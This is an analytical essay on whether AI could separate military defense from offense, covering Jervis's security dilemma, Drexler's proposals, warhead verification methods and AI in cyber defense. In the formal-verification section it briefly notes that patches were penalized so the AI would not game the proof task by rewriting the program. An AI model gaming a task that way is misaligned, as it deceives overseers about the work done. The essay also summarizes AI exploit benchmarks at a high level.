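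He also argues that a technology has no offensive or defensive value apart from where and how skillfully people use it. American equipment was less useful in the jungles of Vietnam than it would presumably have been in Central Europe. Thermal cameras might have made those jungles less of an obstacle. This dependence on context is a serious problem for any universal list of defensive weapons. It matters less to two neighbors, who know the terrain between them and can study each other's forces there. Blagden's point about deception is harder to answer, although he allows that states may have better ways than posture to signal their intentions.

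### Safety without knowing motives

A state may not need to know its neighbor's motives if the neighbor cannot attack successfully. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its neighbor is greedy, that a greedy neighbor would certainly attack, and that an attack would succeed 40 percent of the time. The risk of conquest is then 20 percent. To reduce it to 1 percent through reassurance alone, the neighbor would have to convince the government that the chance it is greedy is only 2.5 percent. Defenses that cut an attack's chance of success to 2 percent would reduce the risk just as much without revealing anything about the neighbor. The risk would probably be even lower, because a greedy state has little reason to start a war it expects to lose.

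Blagden's account supports this reply, even though he rejects posture as a signal. In his view, the balance works by changing each state's decision about whether to fight, so it can prevent an attack even if no state trusts another. In the model by Bressler and colleagues, outcomes are also best under a strong defensive advantage. A defensive advantage may make motives harder to read, as Montgomery argued, but it also makes them less important.

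For this to work, the potential attacker has to believe that an attack would fail, and the defender's advantage has to last. A greedy state that cannot break through its neighbor's defenses has a reason to look for a way around them, as Germany did in the 1930s, and its neighbors cannot know that it has stopped looking. Good defenses at home also do little to protect distant allies or to help in disputes like those between the superpowers in the Third World.

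### Motives that change

Even a government that proves its own intentions cannot bind its successors, so rivals can never be certain that the state won't become greedier. Western leaders who came to trust Gorbachev had good reasons to, but they could not infer from his intentions what the Russian government that invaded Ukraine in 2022 would want.

A defensive posture can give neighbors some protection against a state's later leaders if it takes a long time to reverse. Suppose the state would need three years to rebuild an offensive force, and its neighbors would need one year to strengthen their defenses against it. The neighbors can then be safe without knowing who will govern the state in ten years, provided they notice the rebuilding within the first two years. Khrushchev could suspend his troop cuts with an announcement, but a later Soviet leader would have had to build new missiles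 to replace those Gorbachev destroyed.

That protection lasts only as long as compliance is monitored. On-site inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2001. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

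## The argument that AI could separate defense from offense

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), an essay on how great powers might leave an AI arms race, Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could create both conditions Jervis associated with safety. In a note on Jervis, he wrote that AI could move states from the most dangerous of the four worlds, where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive forces look alike, toward the most stable one. The main difficulty would then be institutional, because governments would have to recognize that they had this option.

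The argument runs across several of his essays and has four premises:

1. AI will greatly expand the capacity to design and build complex systems.
2. Designers can use that capacity to make weapons that are useful for defense and very little else.
3. Inspectors can confirm this limit without learning military secrets.
4. States can then build verified defenses on such a scale that they hold even where attack is cheaper than defense.

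Drexler assumes very capable AI that people can steer. He describes what such AI would make possible but does not predict that governments will use it this way.

In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he gives the order in which he expects the necessary capabilities to arrive. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is already improving quickly at programming and proving theorems. Tools for selective transparency come next, since they depend on trustworthy software. Enormous productive capacity and the rapid deployment of new kinds of systems follow. Overwhelming numbers of verified defenses come last because they depend on everything else. If he is right, factories that could build almost any weapon will exist before the defenses do.

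### Outbuilding a cheaper attack

Drexler's argument applies even if defense costs more than attack. If verification keeps offensive forces very small, defenses can be many times larger, which can make up for a high cost ratio. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he called the concept of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy offense and defense on roughly the same scale.

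A simple calculation, which is not Drexler's, shows how much this could achieve. Suppose two states each have a military budget of B, and one spends all of it on defense. The other claims to do the same but secretly spends a share h on forces that can attack. The first state is safe if its defense budget is at least k times the other's spending on those forces, or B ≥ k × hB. It is therefore safe as long as h is no more than 1/k.

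| k | Largest hidden share the defender can withstand | Amount hidden in a $500 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | $167 billion |
| 20 | 5% | $25 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $0.5 billion |

Without verification, the first state would have to prepare for a rival that spent everything on offense, and it would need k times the rival's budget to do so. With verification, it can be safe on an equal budget even if k is 20, provided inspectors would notice a secret program that took more than a twentieth of the rival's spending. If k is 3, the state would still be safe if inspectors missed a program that took almost a third of that spending.

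When k is around 1,000, the permitted share is so small that defense is no longer a sensible plan. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and a single engineered virus could start a pandemic. Against such weapons, a state has to rely on restraint, such as deterrence or agreed limits between nuclear powers, or on preventing anyone from making the weapon. Drexler gives the example of a pandemic that no one could stop once it had begun. He suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the pathogen. He acknowledges that this level of intervention immediately suggests dystopian prospects, and that governing it is a broader, unsolved problem.

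### Revealing one fact and hiding the rest

A state that opened its weapons to full inspection could prove a great deal about them, but it would also reveal their weaknesses to its rival. Structured transparency is a set of arrangements that let an inspector learn an agreed fact while the rest stays secret. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposed that states use these arrangements to assure each other about their military capabilities.

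*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the problem into five parts. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) compares them to precautions for sending a letter. The last column of the table below applies the five parts to inspecting a nuclear warhead.

| Part | In sending a letter | In inspecting a warhead |
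|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope | The inspector never sees the raw measurements |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The inspector cannot work out the design from the result |
| Input verification | A signature | The object on the stand is the one the host declared |
| Output verification | A wax seal | The equipment did what the two sides agreed |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | Neither side can change the procedure alone |

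These aims conflict because the more the host hides about an object, the harder it is for the inspector to know that it is genuine.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler lists tools for managing the conflict, including automatic redaction, limits on the questions an inspector can ask, set times for access, and permissions that require several parties to agree. He points out that some secrets keep the peace. For example, a state might prove how many missile submarines it has while hiding where they are.

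### Checking a warhead without seeing it

American and Soviet treaties provided for verifying the destruction of missiles and bombers, but not of the warheads they carried. To verify that a state has dismantled a warhead, inspectors have to know that the warhead is real. Otherwise, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) points out, the state could dismantle a fake and hide part of its arsenal elsewhere. But measurements detailed enough to identify a warhead could also reveal its design.

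Cryptographers handle problems of this kind with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end, which opens with a password. A woman who says she knows the password enters by the left or right branch while the checker is out of sight. The checker then calls out the branch by which she must return. If she doesn't know the password, she can obey only if she entered by that branch, so she has one chance in two. Her chance of passing 16 rounds by luck is 1 in 65,536, and the checker never hears the password.

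In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues describe a physical version they built, which compares an object with a reference warhead. Inspectors would know the reference was genuine because, for example, they had chosen it from missiles in active service. The apparatus fires neutrons through the object into tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. Fewer neutrons get through where the object is thick or dense, so the bubbles would normally give a picture of what is inside.

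To prevent this, the host exposes the tubes to neutrons before the test, without the inspector present. Suppose the agreed total is 1,200 bubbles per tube, and a genuine warhead would add 700 to one tube and 300 to another. The host preloads the first with 500 bubbles and the second with 900. After the test, both tubes contain about 1,200, the same as if nothing had been in the beam. A fake that added only 500 to the first tube would leave it at 1,000, a shortfall far larger than the random variation of about 35.

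The host could try to cheat by preloading the tubes to match a fake. The inspector therefore decides at random which preloaded set goes with which object, including the reference. Suppose the host presents nine fakes beside one genuine reference, with nine sets of tubes that match the fakes and one that matches the reference. The host escapes detection only if the inspector gives the reference the right set, a one-in-ten chance. If the measurement also misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host's chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Three independent repetitions would bring it below 1 percent.

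Philippe and colleagues tested the method from a single angle on two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel. A matching arrangement passed, and three altered ones clearly failed. A fourth, in which one aluminum cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker sign of a mismatch, one that chance alone would produce about once in 77 tests.

The method shows that two objects match, but not what either could do in a war. Drexler's argument requires inspectors to confirm that a weapon can do little except defend. Two states might make that possible by agreeing openly on one design, such as a short-range interceptor with no parts worth hiding, and examining a single copy thoroughly. They could then use this kind of comparison to check that the other copies were physically the same.

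### What AI has added so far

Lyu and colleagues, who work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, used AI to remove the need for a reference warhead. In their simulations, a neutron source caused fission in a model warhead. The resulting neutrons passed through a plastic plate with 400 holes, 60 percent of them filled at random, which scrambled the image before it reached 1,024 detectors. The researchers trained a neural network on many such results to detect whether the object contained enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. The simulated fakes included objects with less enriched uranium and a warhead missing 4 of its 12 kilograms.

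The network also accepted loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues counted this as a success because it meant the system did not rely on design secrets. It also means the system verifies material rather than weapons. A host could hand over loose uranium and keep a finished warhead, although it would give up enough uranium to make another.

Under their plan, the two countries would train the network together and seal it before the inspection. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the project team had trained the network on sensitive data but still had to convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets and persuade other countries to accept it.

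An American team took the opposite approach and removed software altogether. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) argued that no one can currently inspect a modern chip's millions of components well enough to rule out hidden functions. They built a measuring device from about 500 simple electrical parts that inspectors can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of these parts handle the sensitive signal.

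The device counts neutrons at two energies, one that uranium-235 absorbs and one that it does not, and the inspector sees only the two counts. Their ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried the device on plutonium, on realistic warhead shapes or on fakes with a misleading shape. They also did not settle how the two sides would certify the parts, since someone could tamper with even a simple component.

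AI may be easier to trust when it interprets evidence that both sides can keep and check. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed that the United States and Russia replace on-site inspections with satellite observation. AI would help detect, classify and count bombers in the images, and each country would open its missile silos when a satellite passed over. If a country also exposed the warheads on its missiles, the other could count them but not tell real ones from decoys, so the count would be an upper limit on the number of real warheads.

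*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies AI to nuclear tests that release only about as much energy as a gram of TNT. It proposes limiting tests to around that level, which would probably stop a country with little nuclear knowledge from developing new warheads. It is unclear whether the limit would restrain countries that already have warheads. The AI method would need other sources of information about the test.

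AI might also act as an intermediary. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests that sufficiently secure AI systems could handle information that parties are now unwilling to share. Two rival governments could each give such a system their secret records and receive only the agreed answer. But both would have to trust the system, the same problem that led Kowitt and colleagues to give up software.

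AI is also making some forces harder to inspect. In *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, Rakotoarimanga (2026) warned that the inspections and missile telemetry on which earlier treaties relied reveal less and less about hypersonic weapons and AI in command systems. The recent results are progress in identifying and counting weapons, but none shows that a weapon is limited to defense.

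### Limits that the owner can remove

Drexler writes of "precisely constrained weapon systems" but gives few examples. A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a mostly admiring essay, complained that Drexler's recent writing consists of vague metaphors that do not explain how anything would work. Drexler responds to doubts about feasibility by saying that any real solution would be as complex as other society-wide systems. He adds what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." This is hard to dispute because "properly positioned" can assume away any difficulty, including that of getting a defense into position without alarming a neighbor.

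A constraint is weak if it exists only in software. A drone might carry enough fuel to fly 500 kilometers but have software that keeps it within 20 kilometers of its base. Its owner could delete that limit the night before an attack. If a rival had spent a tenth of its defense budget on such drones and k was 20, it would have twice as many as an equally rich state could withstand, even though inspectors had seen every one.

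Drexler expects AI to produce software together with mathematical proofs that it behaves as intended, and to help verify supply chains. A proof can show what a program does, but the owner could still install a different one. Even if the two governments required joint approval for every update, the owner would still have the drones in its own hangars and might be able to replace their computers.

Physical limits are much harder to remove than software limits. A drone with a small battery cannot cross a wide border region whatever its software allows, and a launcher set in concrete meets Jervis's test of immobility. Rebuilding thousands of drones with larger batteries would take time, and inspectors might notice. But weapons that cannot travel far also cannot gather where the enemy attacks, so a state needs many more of them. Drexler's emphasis on production helps his case here, because if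 AI makes interceptors cheap and plentiful, a state can afford to cover its whole border with weapons that are individually very limited.

### Finding a small hidden force

Even perfect inspection of declared weapons reveals nothing about weapons that a state has hidden elsewhere. AI can search much more material than human analysts can, but searching for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of a country's 10,000 factories secretly make offensive weapons. An AI system that flags 99 percent of those factories and 1 percent of the others would flag about 10 factories that make the weapons and 100 that don't. To find the weapons, inspectors would also have to visit those 100 factories, which have legitimate secrets to protect.

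Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considered this tension between assurance and exposure. He was writing about limits on training AI systems but drew his warnings from the history of arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

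Daley argued that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more from whatever they see, which gives the host a reason to show them less. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

Drexler's tools for structured transparency partly solve this problem, because they limit what leaves the building as well as what enters it, but his better answer is scale. If k is 3 and defenses are large, the state is still safe if inspectors miss a program that takes a quarter of its rival's budget. The two states could therefore agree to search only for very large programs, which would mean fewer intrusive visits. This would not work at a k of 1,000, because inspectors would have to find a program that took a thousandth of the budget, and the host would have to accept nearly unlimited access.

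### Factories that can change over quickly

Jervis's most stable world depended partly on the warning that neighbors get while an aggressor arms. The capacity that Drexler expects AI to provide would speed up breakout, a rapid move from permitted forces or civilian capacity to forbidden offensive forces. He writes that AI might allow states to change their force postures in months. He also sees it as an advantage that much of the technology and industry states develop for offense can later serve defense, but the same industry could then switch back to offense.

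A hypothetical example shows how this affects warning time. Suppose k is 3 and two states can produce forces at the same rate. One state secretly starts building offensive weapons, and the other notices after a month and puts all its production into defense.

| Monthly production of each state | Defenses already in place | Time until an attack could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 5.5 months |
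| 100 | 120 | 12 days, before the defender has noticed |
| 100 | 1,200 | 5.5 months |

Faster production is disastrous for a state that keeps the same defenses, but a state that expands its defenses in proportion remains as safe as before. This is the best reply to the breakout objection, and it fits Drexler's claim that combining massive defensive deployment with verification can "preclude the deployment of new offensive systems."

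With 1,200 units in place, a defender that never noticed the breakout would be safe for four months. Because attack is cheaper than defense, noticing it immediately would extend that to only six months. Early detection is much more valuable if the defender can also call on allies or threaten retaliation.

A defense might also destroy a rival's new weapons as they leave the factory. But forces that could do this would have to reach deep into the rival's territory, so they would be offensive by any of Jervis's tests.

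### Attacking from behind strong defenses

Defenses can also free their owner to attack, as Egypt's air defenses did in 1973. Drexler says that AI-designed defenses could provide security without threatening others, but this is true only if those others are well defended too. In the calculation with k = 20, a state that secretly spends 5 percent of its budget on offensive forces cannot break through the defenses of an equally rich rival, however safe it is at home.

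A poorer neighbor is in much more danger. If its budget is a tenth as large, the hidden share it can withstand falls from 5 percent to half a percent. Great powers that could no longer fight each other might then find it safer to attack smaller countries, unless the great powers shared their defenses with those countries.

Nuclear forces are a harder case because a shield against retaliation counts as offensive in Jervis's scheme. Drexler accepts that deterrence has kept the nuclear peace even without full verification, but he considers it fragile and prefers a world in which security does not depend on the threat of catastrophe. The transition to that world is dangerous if one side's shield works before the other's.

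### Drexler's payoffs

In *Coercive Cooperation*, each of two powers can seek either defensive stability or domination. Drexler gives these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | +95, +95 | −100, +100 |
| **A seeks domination** | +100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The question marks mean that neither power knows whether it would win an arms race or be destroyed. Drexler thinks governments end up in that corner because they assume defensive stability is impossible and will not accept subordination. He counts deterrence through strength as domination because he thinks the two look the same in practice under such uncertainty.

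Drexler values winning at only 5 points more than cooperating because he expects AI to make everyone much richer. If the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount. A power that holds half of the world economy, and keeps that share while the economy grows a thousandfold, gains ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If it captures 90 percent instead, it gains about 7.5, only 9 percent more. Drexler admits that he may be undervaluing "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil.

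He writes that states with mutual confidence and good information would choose cooperation. But on his own numbers, confidence in the other side's restraint isn't enough, because a power that is sure its rival will cooperate gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. If the arms race is worth 0 on average, the outcomes rank as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Verification can change the choice. If the rival has a chance q of detecting a bid for domination in time to turn it into an ordinary arms race, the bid is worth 100 × (1 − q), which is less than 95 once q is above 5 percent. So if Drexler's payoffs are right, even poor inspectors could deter a power that cares mainly about wealth. Deterring a power that valued victory at 200 would take a detection chance above 52.5 percent.

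The potential victim also has to decide whether cooperation is worth the risk. If inspectors have only a 5 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, cooperating is better than the arms race as long as the rival is less than 50 percent likely to be determined to cheat. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance, cooperating is better until that likelihood reaches about 90 percent. Better inspection therefore does more to reassure a potential victim than to deter a rival motivated by wealth.

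### Whether either side could safely move first

Drexler proposes a "late pivot", in which governments continue to compete for now while analysts prepare plans for a defensive arrangement and experts explore the idea in unofficial talks. When growing uncertainty about the race eventually forces leaders to reconsider, the plans are ready. Verification then supports the first confidence-building steps, and expanded production allows both sides to change their forces quickly. Defense contractors and military laboratories would have reason to go along because they would build the new systems.

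He sees three obstacles: governments may not know that a defensive arrangement is possible, their institutions are organized around winning, and they fear that a rival would exploit any concession. His remedy is "coercive cooperation", in which the side that sees the opportunity for such an arrangement pressures the other to cooperate. The pressure should come mainly from warnings, as Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and war, used the term. A warning describes what will follow from the situation itself, such as the risk of national destruction in an unlimited arms race, whereas a threat is a promise to punish that the threatener might not want to carry out.

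Drexler adds that a rival may be revealing hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it. But a peaceful rival might refuse because it doubts the inspections. Acceptance would also be weak evidence of peaceful intent if Montgomery is right that greedy states, too, choose defensive forces when the defense is strong.

Pressure does not remove the danger of going first. Suppose k is 3 and each side has 100 units of forces that can attack or defend. Each side would need 300 units to be safe.

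- If A converts all its forces into fixed defenses, B becomes completely safe. A still has only 100 units of the 300 it needs, and it can no longer strike back.
- If A keeps its forces and adds 200 units of fixed defenses, A becomes safe and B does not. B can see the defenses going up and has a reason to attack before A finishes them.
- If both sides repeatedly retire 10 of the original units and add 20 units of fixed defenses, both are safe after five rounds. Each then has 50 units that can attack and 100 that can only defend.

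In the last case, either side can take the first step alone. If A completes one round and B does nothing, A can stop there. It would have 110 units for its defense instead of 100 and would have lost only a tenth of its ability to strike back. Survivable nuclear forces would also make larger first steps less risky, provided the new defenses could not block retaliation.

Small steps work less well if AI lets one side move much faster than the other. A state that could add 200 units of defenses in a single round would frighten its rival as much as in the second case. Drexler recognizes that a side that believed it was losing might strike first, for example by setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to destroy electronics, including data centers, without directly killing anyone. Daley's objection applies to the side that is ahead. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would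 have little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival, and verification cannot make a state want restraint. Drexler replies that no one can be confident of winning, but a government might still believe it can win.

Drexler's recommended first steps avoid most of these risks. Rivals could work together on verification methods, safety standards and defensive technology without changing their forces. Such projects would produce useful knowledge, but they would not show whether either side was willing to give anything up.

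Governments are currently moving the other way. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, although it describes agreements on AI and nuclear weapons as having some promise. Drexler thinks the preparation can go ahead without political support, since planners can develop options that their leaders have not endorsed. That is plausible for studies and prototypes, but matched reductions would need inspections that both governments accept. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

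## Software as a test: cyber attack and defense

Drexler expects provably secure software to come before the other capabilities in his plan, so software gives the earliest evidence of whether AI can separate defense from offense. It is also a hard case, because the same search for flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Many break-ins begin with a flaw in a program, such as a mistake that lets an outsider read or overwrite its memory. Someone who finds the flaw can write a patch to repair it or an exploit to break in.

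Whether offense can be told from defense may depend on whether we look at the AI model that does the searching, the product it makes (a proof, a patch or an exploit) or the posture of its operator. One model can make all of these products, and an operator that publishes a hundred patches may still be keeping an exploit in reserve.

### Breaking in to defend

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) argues that states frighten one another when they enter each other's networks to protect their own. A state that wants the option of disabling a rival's power grid usually has to get inside it well in advance, to learn how it works and write code for it. *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017), a review of the book, describes Nitro Zeus, an operation in which American hackers penetrated Iran's financial, transportation and air defense systems in case talks over its nuclear program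 failed.

States also break into computers for defensive reasons. The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) once got into the computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned who their past victims were, whom they planned to target next and what tools they used. A cyberattack is much easier to block if the defender knows about it beforehand.

A government that discovers an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intrusion is meant for attack or defense. The purpose can also change without a new break-in. Buchanan pointed out that the data-wiping attacks on Sony and the oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

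In Jervis's theory, the dilemma eases when defense has the advantage or when others can recognize a state's forces as defensive. Buchanan thought neither condition held in cyberspace. He accepted the common view that attackers have the advantage there. Defenders who try to compensate by entering foreign networks threaten the owners of those networks, and their intrusions look like preparations for an attack.

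Verification has the same problem. A satellite can count tanks without entering a country, but Kello explained that a state can assess a rival's cyber weapons only by getting deep into the rival's computers. The inspection would therefore be as alarming as the weapons. Code also takes up almost no physical space, so inspectors have very little to look for.

In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a symposium on Buchanan's book, Jon Lindsay argued that cyber operations might even moderate the security dilemma. Leaders hesitate to use these operations, which seem provocative, early in a crisis, and later they prefer conventional weapons, which they understand better and expect to work better. Rivals can therefore compete in cyberspace without going to war. Nina Kollars objected that Buchanan considered only states. A government that isn't sure whether a foreign state or a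 freelance hacker attacked it may hold back, although an aggressor could exploit that doubt.

These replies suggest that the dilemma may do less damage than Buchanan feared, but they don't make an intrusion any easier to interpret. Rebecca Slayton challenged his other premise, arguing that cyberspace has no general offensive advantage because the balance depends on the particular attacker and defender. If she is right, a defender can improve the balance with better software, and would then have less need to watch its enemies from inside their networks.

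### Proofs as fortifications

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing. Ordinary testing tries some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them up to a stated limit. A finished proof is the closest thing in software to a fort, because it protects the program it describes and nobody can use it to break into another.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years. In late 2025 Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Willison, 2025). Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs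 use). Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem.

The project built on fuzzing, a kind of testing that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into proofs:

1. They compiled the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Added checks made hidden memory errors cause a crash.
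2. Software combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the claim that the program never crashes.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the claim in Rocq, a language in which a computer can check every step.
4. If Claude found a real flaw, it patched the library and proved the claim for the repaired version. The system penalized patches, so that Claude would not make the task easy by rewriting the program until it could not crash.

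Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses, covering every input smaller than 64 megabytes. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but people don't have to read it because the checker verifies it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

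### What the proofs leave out

A proof about a harness covers only the way that harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a library lets programs read data in pieces. The harness opens the data, reads once and stops, and a proof that it never crashes would be correct. But the library compares each request with the total length of the data instead of the length that remains. A program that has 64 bytes of data and asks for 40 bytes twice will read 16 bytes past the end, and those bytes might be secret.

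Lim and colleagues therefore used AI agents to write harnesses that allow every legitimate order of calls, and released them for 29 libraries as open challenges. These harnesses are harder to prove because the sequences of calls can be of any length.

A program that never crashes can still do harm. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify the core of a small operating system and found 11 bugs. But they had not yet proved that one running program cannot leak data to another. Anthropic's proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a modeled RISC-V machine, while most personal computers and servers use x86 processors and run many things at once. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets.

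The parts that a proof takes for granted can also fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The flaw was in the supporting code of Lean, the language used for the proof, not in the verified program.

AI is quickly removing some of these limits. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering an entire Linux program on an x86 processor. In November, *SafeJIT* (2026) presented a small JavaScript engine, the kind of program browsers use to run code from websites, and a proof that it never crashes on either type of processor. AI agents guided by one researcher wrote the engine and about 485,000 lines of proof in four weeks.

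Proofs that cover only part of a program still leave an attacker a good chance of breaking in. In the earlier example of a program with ten flaws, where the attacker and the defender each found half of them, the chance of a break-in was 94 percent. If proofs had ruled out eight of the ten flaws, the chance would be 44 percent, and if they had ruled out nine, it would be 25 percent.

### What can be told apart

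A proof is easier to classify than the other things an AI can make while examining a program.

| Product | Use in defense | Use in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Rules out a class of flaws | None against the program it covers |
| Patch | Repairs a flaw | Shows where the flaw is in copies that nobody has updated |
| Report of a flaw | Tells the maintainer what to repair | Tells an attacker where to break in |
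| Exploit | Shows that a flaw is serious and tests the repair | Breaks in |

Trying to prove that software is safe can also help an attacker. When Claude tried and failed to prove that a library was safe, the reason was sometimes a real flaw. Another operator could run the same process on a rival's software and keep any flaws secret. Exploits can also reach people their makers never intended. Sebenius (2017) described a worldwide ransomware attack that apparently used tools stolen from the NSA.

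Proofs could ease Buchanan's dilemma without making intrusions easier to interpret. A government that trusted its own software would have less reason to enter foreign networks to look for planned attacks. It could also publish its proofs, which a rival could check without breaking in. But it might still want to spy or prepare its own attacks, and strong defenses would give it less reason to fear retaliation. The proofs would show the rival that the government's software was hard to break into, but would reveal nothing about the exploits the government was keeping.

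### Taking the attack out of a model

Being able to tell a defensive AI model from an offensive one might help governments. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested one way of making a model less useful for attack when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

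Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this skill to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. It gave each model the source code of real software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program with its usual protections on. To pass, a model had to make the program run any code the model supplied, within three attempts.

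| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Someone with several flaws to choose from would hardly notice the difference.

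This suggests that skill at attack comes largely from general skill at programming. To repair a flaw or exploit it, a model has to understand how the program handles memory and how it would respond to unusual input. So even if an inspector confirmed that a developer had removed every document about hacking from the training data, the model could still be a capable attacker.

One experiment can't show that separation is impossible, since Moonshot tried only one method and others might remove more. A fuller test would also measure how well each version finds and repairs flaws. If a cut reduced a model's ability to attack by 50 points and its ability to repair by 5, the model would be meaningfully more defensive, but if both fell by the same amount, it would only be weaker.

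Moonshot's case for releasing K3.1 Pro depended more on better models already being available than on what kind of model it was. Moonshot said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review. This argument is about the offense-defense balance, and it could be right even if nobody can tell an offensive model from a defensive one.

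### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each. Some of the arguments seem to contradict one another. For example, attackers need only one success, but they also have to get through every layer of defense.

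A network can be easy to break into and still protect its most valuable data. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of getting into each of 20 computers, the chance of getting into at least one is 64 percent. But if the data lies behind five further barriers, and the attacker has an even chance of passing each, the chance of passing all five is only 3 percent. AI that helps attackers try more computers makes a break-in more likely, while AI that helps defenders add barriers makes the data harder to reach.

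CSET concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will favor offense or defense. AI could do defensive work that currently overwhelms people, but it will also make the digital world larger and more complex, and AI components often have weaknesses of their own. Companies that remove manual controls because AI runs their systems may find it harder to recover from an attack. Defenders can slow attackers down, so they stand to gain more from AI if it performs their tasks reliably and they keep up with newly discovered flaws. CSET considered this outcome far from guaranteed.

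Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, was more confident that AI helps defenders. He argued that cyber offense requires creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defense depends on recognizing patterns, which they do very well. States that invest in automating defense should therefore have a growing advantage over those that prioritize automating offense.

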